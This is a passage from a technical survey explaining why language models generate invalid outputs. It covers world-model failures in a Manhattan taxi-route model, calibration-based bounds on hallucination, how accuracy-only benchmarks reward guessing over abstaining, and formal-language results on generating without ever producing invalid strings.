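The 6% are illegal turns that the model sampled even though it gave them very little probability. There were about 100 of them out of probably around a million turns, so the total probability the model gives to illegal turns in ordinary states must be about one in 10,000. Cutting off turns with very low probability would prevent these, but most of the illegal turns came from states in which the model gave illegal turns much more probability.

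To test their explanation, the researchers edited the network while it ran. The last column of the table shows the effect of removing all position activity except the signal for the true intersection. In a similar experiment on rides with detours, random edits of the same size removed at most 9% of the illegal probability. When the researchers instead added the true intersection's feature after every turn of each ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

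These repairs show that the rest of the network can use the map when the position is clear. They are not a practical fix, because the researchers had to supply the correct position from outside. Even with the repairs, 2.7% of rides include an illegal turn and more than a quarter of detoured rides fail, so an unclear position is not the only problem.

### Rare states produce most of the failures

The typical test ride has a destination 32 turns away, compared with 9 in training. Because the model wanders like its training data, it is often still far from the destination late in a test ride. Beckmann and colleagues looked at states in which the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. These make up 5.4% of states in the test, but 0.1% in held-out rides like those used for training. They account for 57.4% of the illegal turns in the test, so an illegal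 turn is about 24 times as likely in one of these states as elsewhere in the test.

The training objective does little to correct this. If the model gave illegal turns 10% of its probability in every such state, its average loss on training-like rides would rise by only about 0.0001 nats per turn. In the test, the same fault would raise the average loss by more than 50 times as much.

Detours cause similar problems. Vafa's harder version of the detour test forces the model's least probable legal turn 75% of the time. Each forced turn weakened the position signal no more than the model's own turns did. But the least probable turn nearly always leads away from the destination, so repeated detours left the taxi far from it late in the ride, on routes that training had made very unlikely. About a quarter of these rides ended in an illegal turn.

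The compression test has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed. In all of them, the network had correctly identified the shared intersection at the end of both routes. The failures came later, during the long continuations. When they kept the routes the same and only moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A failed pair therefore doesn't show that the model mistook one intersection for two.

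### What an illegal turn says about the rules

A model can produce an illegal turn because it hasn't learned a rule, because it has lost track of its position, or because sampling happened to pick an unlikely turn. The output looks the same in all three cases. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller model as it trained on random walks and found that it learned the rules long before it could keep its routes on real streets.

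| Training steps | Intersections with exactly the right legal turns | Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | Test rides with no illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 38.6% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 95.0% |

After 10,000 steps, the model had learned the legal turns at nearly every intersection, but more than half of its test rides still included an illegal turn. Judging the model by these rides alone would greatly underestimate how much of the street map it had learned.

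A model that has lost track of its position has epistemic uncertainty, so some of the probability it gives to illegal turns may be a sensible hedge over the turns that are legal at the intersections where it might be. But in 24% of the failures, weaker signals from other intersections pushed the model towards illegal turns even though the true intersection had the strongest signal, which looks more like faulty computation than hedging.

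For the models trained on shortest paths, failure to learn the map remains a good explanation. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on them and recovered the right set of legal turns for only 18% of intersections with the shortest-path model and 22% with the noisy-path model. Vafa and colleagues found that classifiers can read the taxi's current position from both models more than 90% of the time, but the models don't seem to connect that position to a reliable list of legal turns.

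The two papers also use different standards. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a model has recovered the map by the sequences it allows, and by that standard the random-walk model fails, whatever causes its mistakes. The cause makes no difference to a passenger either, but it does affect the remedy. A model that hasn't learned the map needs data that reveal it, while a model that loses track of its position needs training on long and unusual routes, or a better way to track its position.

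### Longer training and other objectives

Later experiments improved the Manhattan results considerably. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained new models on the random walks. These had 48 layers, like Vafa's, but were less than a quarter as wide and were trained for six passes through the data instead of one.

They also compared the usual training objective, predicting the next token, with two that predict several tokens ahead and with their own, *next-latent prediction*. Their method adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This encourages the transformer to keep everything it needs for later predictions in its current state, instead of searching back through the whole sequence each time.

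| Training objective | Valid rides on unfamiliar trips | Compression score | Valid rides with detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens, predicted separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens, predicted jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and next internal state | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

All four models scored perfectly on the legality of single next turns. The maps drawn from their rides still contained false streets, but the map from the model trained with next-latent prediction had only a few, mostly local.

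Much of the improvement also appeared with ordinary next-token training. In Beckmann and colleagues' own test, 3.3% of rides included an illegal turn after next-token training and 2.7% after next-latent prediction, compared with 8.5% for Vafa's larger model. They caution that longer training may explain part of the smaller models' advantage. The new objective did reduce how often the model lost track of its position, from 0.56% of steps to 0.24%, compared with 1.52% for the larger model.

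Results for predicting several tokens ahead are mixed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this method improved both compression and resistance to detours in 12-layer models trained for 30 passes through the data. In Teoh's experiments, it improved resistance to detours but not compression.

None of these objectives adds examples of the rare states in which most illegal turns occur. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training directly on rides that are long and still far from their destination.

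## Birthdays mentioned only once

A network can learn the rules of Othello or the streets of Manhattan because every game or ride in its training data is evidence about the others. But knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so a model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training text.

Suppose a model has to give such a birthday as one of 365 dates. If we ignore leap years and small seasonal differences, each date has a probability of 1/365. A model that predicts these probabilities has a loss of log 365, or 5.90 nats, whatever the true date is. A model that instead puts 99% on one guessed date and spreads 1% over the rest has a loss of only 0.01 nats if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, which happens 364 times in 365, the loss is 10.50 nats, so the average loss is about 10.5 nats.

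An even spread of probability over the 365 possible birthdays is the posterior predictive distribution, so no other prediction has a lower expected loss. But it puts 364/365 of the probability, or 99.7%, on false dates.

A model that confidently favors one date is wrong as often as a model that spreads its probability evenly. If every date is equally likely to be the true one, the expected probability on the true date is the average of the model's 365 probabilities, which is 1/365 however the model distributes them. Log loss therefore affects how a model spreads its guesses, but not how often they are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday can be wrong less often only by sometimes declining to name a date.

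### Calibration and missing facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* how often a model should make this kind of error. They start with a prior over possible worlds. Each world is a probability distribution over documents, and its facts are the statements that have some chance of appearing in them. Every other statement is a hallucination, which matches the definition of an impossible output. One world is real, and the training set is n independent documents from it. The learner sees only these documents, so many sets of facts remain possible.

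The analysis assumes that each document contains at most one statement of fact, that the training documents contain no falsehoods, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The most important assumption is regularity, which means that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing in a document. The learner therefore can't use patterns to tell unseen facts from falsehoods.

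Kalai and Vempala define calibration for whole statements, not tokens. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the group of statements to which it gives probability z has an average true probability of z. *Miscalibration* is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and these group averages, which ranges from 0 to 1. The even spread over 365 dates has no miscalibration, because one date has a true probability of 1 and the others have 0, for an average of 1/365.

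A calibrated model has to give the statements absent from its training data a total probability close to the missing mass. Nearly all of these statements are false and nothing marks out the true ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on false statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 300·|F|/|H| − 7/√n

The once-only share, or Good–Turing estimate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. |F| is the number of facts and |H| is the number of false statements. For a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points.

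The third term is small only if there are an enormous number of false statements for each true one, as in Kalai and Vempala's main example of who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Birthdays have only 364 false statements for each true one, so the term is 82 percentage points and the bound is almost useless. Birthdays also violate regularity, because a document that gives someone's birthday rules out the other 364 dates.

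The theory doesn't predict every kind of false statement. Authors and publishers list most articles in several places, so few article titles should appear only once in a large training set. Yet language models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors have another cause, such as limited capacity. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule that separates true from false statements.

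### Generating valid statements and recognizing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a more general bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing generating valid statements with recognizing them. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and suppose that the real data contain only valid ones. Now make up a test in which half the statements come from the real data and half are random errors, each equally likely. The task is to answer "Is this valid?" for each statement. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It classifies a statement as valid if its probability for the statement is above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The inequality is

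err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the total probability the model gives to errors when it generates statements, and err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid" test. There are |V| valid statements and |E| errors. T is the set of statements above the threshold, and δ = |q(T) − p(T)| is the difference between the model's total probability for T and the true probability.

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately:

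- **Above the threshold**, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- **Below the threshold**, the mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. Each has half its true probability in the test, so twice their total weight is the true probability of everything below the threshold. The model's total probability for this region differs from the true one by δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, since there are at most |V| of them with a probability of at most 1/|E| each. The rest must be on errors.

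Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

The lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) check the inequality against models that never make errors, including one that always answers "I don't know". The unknown birthday allows a similar check. Suppose half the real answers to a question about it give the date and half are "I don't know". Both answers are valid, so |V| is 2, |E| is 364, and |V|/|E| is 0.5%.

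| Model's answers | 2·err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half "I don't know", half spread evenly over all dates | 50% | 0% | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Half "I don't know", half one wrong date | 50.3% | 50% | Below 0 | 50% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 50% | Below 0 | 0% |
| Half "I don't know", half the true date | 0% | 0% | Below 0 | 0% |

The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its guesses evenly. When δ is large, the bound no longer guarantees errors, but a model can still make them, as the model that always gives the same wrong date does.

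### Why training reduces δ

Log loss pushes δ towards zero. Take a model, multiply its probability for every statement in T by 1 + a, and rescale so that all the probabilities again sum to one. The expected loss changes by

log(1 + a·q(T)) − p(T)·log(1 + a)

At a = 0, the slope of this expression is q(T) − p(T), which has absolute value δ. Unless δ is zero, a small adjustment in one direction or the other lowers the loss. For example, if a model answers "I don't know" 99% of the time but that answer appears in only half the data, scaling down its probability lowers the loss. Training should therefore make δ small if the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

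A small δ doesn't require much knowledge. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of zero. The argument is about expected loss on the real distribution, so it doesn't guarantee good calibration for a network that overfits a finite training set.

### What a 20% once-only share predicts

The same researchers also proved a theorem that suits birthdays better than the earlier one. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of the answers to other questions. The data either give this answer or abstain. Let s be the share of the N training examples that answer a question no other example answers. For any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

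err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays |E| is 364, so the second term is only 0.5 percentage points.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers the learner has not seen, so those answers can be treated as if they were chosen at random after training. No matter how the trained model classifies the 365 dates for an unseen birthday, it is wrong on average on half of the validity test for that birthday. Doubling the error that unseen birthdays add to the whole test gives the missing mass, which s estimates.

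The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that comes close to the bound. It memorizes every answer in the training data, abstains as often as the data do, and otherwise spreads its guesses evenly over the possible answers to an unseen question. For birthdays, its error rate is at most 364/365 of s, plus 13/√N. With a once-only share of 20%, the formulas give these limits:

| Training examples | Least possible error rate if δ = 0 | Highest error rate for the calibrated learner |
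|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarize this as an error rate of at least 20%, which is a good approximation for a very large training set.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose 1,000 mentions of birthdays cover 50 famous people 16 times each and 200 other people once each. The once-only share is 20%, although 80% of the people appear only once. The learner in the proof knows all 250 birthdays. Its errors concern people who don't appear in the training data, and the once-only share estimates how often questions will be about them. The estimate assumes that new questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the error rate will be higher.

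Facts that appear many times can still cause errors if the model represents them badly. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't use the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the same sentence starts with "He" half the time, any trigram model will be wrong at least half the time, no matter how much training text it has. Kalai and colleagues give counting letters as a modern example. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found the one D.

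### Changing the once-only share

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared in training data. They first trained bigram models on lists that each gave an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

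A calibrated model should have shown a rise about twice as steep, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which increased along with the once-only share. The bigram models may also have made errors because they predict each item only from the one before it, so they can join the first half of one true list to the second half of another. Miao and Kearns found that models with longer contexts memorized more and hallucinated less.

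The researchers then made models miscalibrated on purpose. Counting about 6% of the 5,000 training lists an extra time halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every list twice had no effect, because all the probabilities stayed the same.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 made-up biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. For one of them, T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions then stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. For two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Miscalibration can therefore lower the error rate, but only if it moves probability toward correct outputs. Miao and Kearns think repetition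 works by concentrating probability on facts the model has learned well, and they warn that it could make a model produce those facts too often.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies unseen statements that are true. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no room for such statements, so Uzunoglu and colleagues added a group of candidates that the training data make plausible but do not confirm or rule out. If 20% of the probability a model gives to these candidates falls on true ones, the model should make one discovery for every four errors.

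In one study, researchers trained language models to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements, structure and desired properties, then tested them on materials added to a database after the training data's cutoff. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, found 21.3% of the test materials when this share was 0% and 27.8% when it was 100%. Raising the share led the model to propose more new formulas, and both discoveries and hallucinations increased in a separate test on unseen materials from the older version of the database.

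The trend also appeared when the researchers held the number of different combinations constant, so greater variety alone doesn't explain it. It disappeared when they trained on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once. The extra passes increased calibration error most where the once-only share was high. The researchers built these training sets to have particular once-only shares instead of sampling them at random from the database, so the shares don't directly estimate the missing mass. The experiment therefore supports the theory's general prediction more than its exact bound.

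### Any probability outside the training data

A miscalibrated model can also hallucinate, for example by always naming the same wrong date. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) therefore replaced calibration with a simpler condition. A model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and its innovation rate is the total probability it gives them.

One direction of their result is immediate. If the training data contain no falsehoods, every false statement lies outside them, so a model can't hallucinate without innovating. For the other direction, suppose there are at most K facts and |U| unseen statements, all equally likely to be true. Any unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/|U|, so a model that innovates will hallucinate with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

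Suppose there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, and a model gives 30% of its probability to unseen statements. By the same reasoning, at least 29.97% of its total probability will be on false ones on average. With 99% confidence, at least 27% will be.

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. Most of the statements are false if a model spreads its probability over many unseen ones, and if it concentrates on a single unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false. More training data helps only if it reduces the innovation rate. Kalai and Vempala needed to assume equal expected probabilities to get a bound that does not weaken as the training set grows. Das and Srivastava do not make that assumption.

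But their result still depends on the assumption that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. Unlike birthdays, Othello has rules that apply to new games, so a model can constantly produce games it hasn't seen with very few errors. Li and colleagues' model did this after a first move that was missing from its training games.

Das and Srivastava tested n-gram models on made-up biographies and found that the innovation rate exactly equaled the hallucination rate, which they acknowledge was to be expected from data with so little structure. They then trained n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review, and the share of rejected texts closely followed the innovation rate. This test measures whether a text makes sense, not whether it is true. Nobody has shown that the two rates are so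 close for large language models.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala reject the claim that their theorem means language models will always hallucinate, a conclusion some writers have drawn from results like these. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text, because people answer many questions that the system would decline. The bounds apply to models that match the distribution of their training data. Base models are trained to do this, but later training can change the goal.

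Abstaining also fits Das and Srivastava's condition. If "I don't know" appears in the training data, a model that gives this answer is not innovating.

In the birthday example, log loss heavily penalizes abstaining more often than real answers do. When real answers give the date half the time, a calibrated model without the date has an average loss of 3.64 nats and names a false date 49.9% of the time. If the model instead abstains 99% of the time, it names a false date only 1% of the time, but its loss rises to 5.26 nats. A developer who wants the model to abstain this often has to train it for something other than predicting the data.

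OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, adds that abstaining well doesn't require a large model. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, but a model with some knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. The theory doesn't rule out a model that makes no errors, but such a model may have to leave out valid answers. Other theorists have studied this trade-off directly.

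### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers usually train a base model further, which can reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models makes this harder. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. So however uncertain the model is, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

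Of ten widely used benchmarks examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its instructions, an abstention might still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give zero for abstaining. If an answer has a probability c of being correct, its expected score is

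c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t)

The expected gain is positive exactly when c is greater than the threshold t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. For a random guess at a birthday, a penalty of 1/364 of a point cancels the expected gain.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties to the main benchmarks and stating them in each question, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and abstain when the penalty is high.

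They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Without a stated rubric, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors. When instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test had come from abstaining.

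The researchers then tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every question twice and then checked whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. Each cell in the table shows the result without the check, then with it. The scores in the last two columns subtract one point for each wrong answer.

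| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check greatly reduced wrong answers, but every model also gave fewer correct ones, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When wrong answers were penalized, the check improved every score, whether or not the question stated the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised scores without the check, because the models adjusted their answers.

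When there was no penalty and the instructions were always to answer, the researchers changed the procedure so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The check then improved accuracy by one or two percentage points.

These experiments show which methods a scoring rule would favor, but not how much accuracy scores have influenced developers or how many hallucinations would disappear if benchmarks changed.

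### Calibration after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that later training changes calibration comes from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn more reward. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the later version was noticeably worse. Kalai and Vempala reprint the comparison as an example of the trade-off their theory predicts, since the later training also reduced hallucinations. But choosing among four given answers is a much easier test of calibration than generating statements, and the comparison covers only one model, now several generations old.

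Newer results show that models can be poorly calibrated and still make many errors. In the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues also told models that they would lose 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the consistency check their average scores were below zero, which is worse than never answering. The models were overconfident about which questions they could answer. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were correct.

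Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, also asks models to state their confidence. Kalai and colleagues report that most models on its leaderboard had a calibration error above 70%, when none answered more than 30% of the questions correctly. They caution against using calibration error to measure hallucination, because a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% stated confidence, has no calibration error.

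Neither of these newer results compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether that training caused the overconfidence. They do show that losing calibration isn't enough to stop a model from inventing answers. The probability has to move to "I don't know" or to the right answer, and in these models much of it was still on wrong answers.

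## Learning a language from valid sentences alone

A larger training set repeats more facts, so fewer facts appear only once, which weakens the bounds on calibrated models. But for many collections of possible languages, a learner that sees only valid examples cannot cover everything valid while producing nothing invalid, even with unlimited examples and computing power.

The results use *formal languages*, which are sets of strings over a finite alphabet. A string is valid if it is in the set and invalid otherwise. A language doesn't assign probabilities to strings, so it corresponds to the support of a data-generating process, and an invalid string corresponds to an impossible output. All possible strings can be put in one numbered list, so examples can use whole numbers in place of strings.

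### Why examples never refute a guess that is too large

E. Mark Gold introduced the basic model in 1967. A teacher picks a language from a collection that the learner knows, then shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

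Suppose the true set is one of {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, or the set of all positive integers. If the learner guesses {1, …, 5} and the teacher shows 7, the learner knows its guess was too small. But if the learner guesses all the positive integers when the true set is {1, …, 7}, no example will ever contradict it.

A learner that always guesses the smallest set that fits the examples will eventually be right about any finite set, but if the teacher is showing all the positive integers, it will keep changing its guess forever. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains why no other rule can learn every finite set and the infinite one too. The teacher repeats 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then shows 1 and 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the teacher keeps showing that finite set, and the learner fails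 to learn it. If the learner makes them all, the teacher ends up showing every positive integer, and the learner never settles on the infinite set.

Johnson also corrects some common misreadings of the theorem. Learnability depends on the collection of languages the learner must choose from, not on how complicated any one language is. A collection of one language is trivial to learn, however intricate its grammar, and so is an infinite collection in which no two languages share a string. Giving the learner more memory or a clever bias doesn't help, because the argument applies to every rule for guessing.

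Labeled examples help. If the teacher also shows invalid numbers and marks them as invalid, the learner can guess all the positive integers until it sees an invalid number. It then knows that the set is finite and can switch to the cautious rule.

### Generating without knowing the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, gave the learner an easier task. After each example, the learner must output a string the teacher has not yet shown, rather than name the language. It succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some point on, though it is never told whether an output was valid. Every language in the collection is infinite, so there is always a new valid string to generate.

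They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every *countable* collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. The languages that computer programs can recognize form such a collection.

Generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples fails when a language listed before the true one contains all of its strings plus some invalid ones. No example will rule that larger language out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore selects smaller candidates. They call a language *critical* if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. Each critical language therefore lies inside the critical languages before it.

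The true language becomes critical after finitely many examples and stays critical. Any language earlier on the list that doesn't contain the whole true language is missing at least one of the true language's strings, and is ruled out when the teacher shows that string. Only finitely many languages come earlier on the list, so eventually every earlier language that remains contains the true one.

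After t examples, the algorithm finds the last critical language among the first t languages and outputs a new string from it. Once the true language is critical and among the first t, the last critical language is either the true one or a subset of it, so the output is valid. But the algorithm never detects that it has reached this point, so it keeps moving to smaller languages.

As a small example shows, this can make the learner miss almost the whole language, even though every output is valid. Suppose the list begins with all the positive integers. The nth language after that contains the numbers 1 to n and all multiples of 10^n, so it is one of Gold's finite sets with an endless tail. The true language is all the positive integers, and the teacher shows each number twice, in order. When the learner has seen 1 to 5, the last critical language is 1 to 5 plus the multiples of 100,000, so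 the learner outputs 100,000. Among the first million numbers, it generates only 2 and the six powers of ten from 10 to 1,000,000.

### What it takes to cover everything

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this loss. In their main setting, the learner trains on n examples drawn independently from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string in the true language and to no others. They call the learner *consistent* if, as n grows, the probability that the trained generator can produce an invalid string or repeat a training example goes to zero. It has *breadth* if the probability that the generator can produce every valid string outside the training set goes to one. Consistency corresponds to a finite reverse KL divergence, and breadth to a finite forward KL divergence.

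If a countable collection of languages is not identifiable in the limit, no learner can be both consistent and broad for every language in it. This theorem covers learners whose generators have a decidable support, meaning a program can determine whether the generator could ever produce a given string. Every generator that builds text one token at a time meets this condition. If the collection is identifiable, some learner is both consistent and broad. If breadth is not required, every countable collection has a consistent learner, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of training examples.

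The proof shows that a learner could use a generator with both properties to identify the true language. The generator's range would eventually match that language, so the learner could compare the range with the candidates and pick the right one. Gold's theorem rules out such identification for many collections of languages.

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections are identifiable. Each language L in the collection needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of strings from L such that no language in the collection that contains the tell-tale lies strictly inside L. In Gold's example, the positive integers have no tell-tale. If m is the largest number in a proposed tell-tale, the set {1, …, m} contains the tell-tale and lies strictly inside the positive integers.

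*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives a collection for which no generator of any kind can have breadth. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) then drops the condition on the support and returns to a teacher who chooses the order. It shows that a learner can eventually generate all the unseen valid strings, and nothing else, exactly when the collection meets Angluin's condition.

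They also asked what happens if the learner may leave out finitely many valid strings. The learner can then succeed on somewhat more collections. One such collection contains the set of all positive integers and, for each number, the set that lacks only that number. The learner can generate every unseen number except the smallest. If 5 is invalid, the learner eventually leaves out only 5. If every number is valid, it always leaves out one valid number, but which one changes over time.

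The learner's range never stops changing in that last case. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if the range has to stop changing, the collection must meet Angluin's full condition, even when the learner may omit finitely many strings. The *regular languages*, those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize, are much simpler than human languages, yet they don't meet even the weaker condition.

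The powers-of-ten list doesn't meet the condition either, and a teacher can exploit this by showing strings from one of the smaller languages until the learner's range shrinks to fit it. If that never happens, the learner has failed on that language. Otherwise, the teacher moves to a later language that contains everything shown so far and repeats this. The teacher eventually shows every positive integer, but the learner's range repeatedly shrinks to a language that leaves out infinitely many of them.

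### Two hypotheses and truthful data

The collections above are infinite, but a learner can also fail when it has only two models to choose from. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, studied *proper* learners, which must choose one model from a fixed set even if none matches the data.

In the simplest construction, all the training data come from a set A. One model produces only strings from a set B, the other only strings from a set C, and the three sets don't overlap. The true statements are those in A plus those in either B or C, but not both. The training data are all true and look the same in both cases, so the learner can do no better than choose between the models at random. If it chooses the wrong one, every output is false, although the other model would have produced only true statements.

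Wu and colleagues call this example "fairly pathological" because the data don't overlap with either model's outputs. Their main theorem uses data that overlap with both. One model generates numbers spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other does the same between 0.5 and 1. In one possible world, the valid outputs are all the numbers in the lower half and a finite set of scattered points in the upper half. Half of the training examples come from the lower half and the rest from the scattered points. The other possible world is the mirror image.

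If there are enough scattered points, the training examples look evenly spread from 0 to 1 in both worlds. Seeing the same point twice would reveal the difference, but with 1,000 examples and 100 million scattered points, the chance of that is about 0.1%. One model is always right and the other is almost always wrong, yet for any proper learner and any number of examples, there is a case where the learner picks the wrong model more than a third of the time. Log loss doesn't help the learner choose, because each model gives zero probability to about half of the data and so has infinite forward KL.

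A learner that isn't restricted to the two models can avoid falsehoods by repeating its training examples, but then it never produces anything new. Generalizing safely requires some prior information about what the set of true statements can look like. Wu and colleagues proved that if this set belongs to a known class with a finite *VC dimension*, there is a learner that rarely hallucinates and whose model contains as much information as the source of the data. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that sets in the class can divide into valid and invalid in every possible way.

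Intervals, for example, have a VC dimension of 2. A learner that knows the valid numbers form an interval can safely generate anything between the smallest and largest examples. Sets of scattered points have no finite VC dimension, because any selection of points could be the valid one. A finite VC dimension isn't always enough for a proper learner. Wu and colleagues give a case with two models and two possible sets of true statements in which every proper learner must hallucinate.

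### Asking whether an output is valid

Another remedy, proposed by Hanneke, Kalai, Kamath and Tzamos (2018) in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, is to give the learner random real examples and also let it check whether any output it chooses is invalid. The learner must give the real data as high a likelihood as possible while almost never generating anything invalid. They studied the case where no available model matches the data, in which maximizing likelihood alone can produce a model that often generates nonsense.

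In both of Wu's constructions, it is practically enough for the learner to ask one question, whether an output drawn from one of the models is invalid. But in general, a model's invalid outputs may be hard to find. Hanneke and his co-authors proved that a proper learner may need exponentially many questions. They also gave an algorithm that needs only polynomially many, but the model it returns may not be in the original set.

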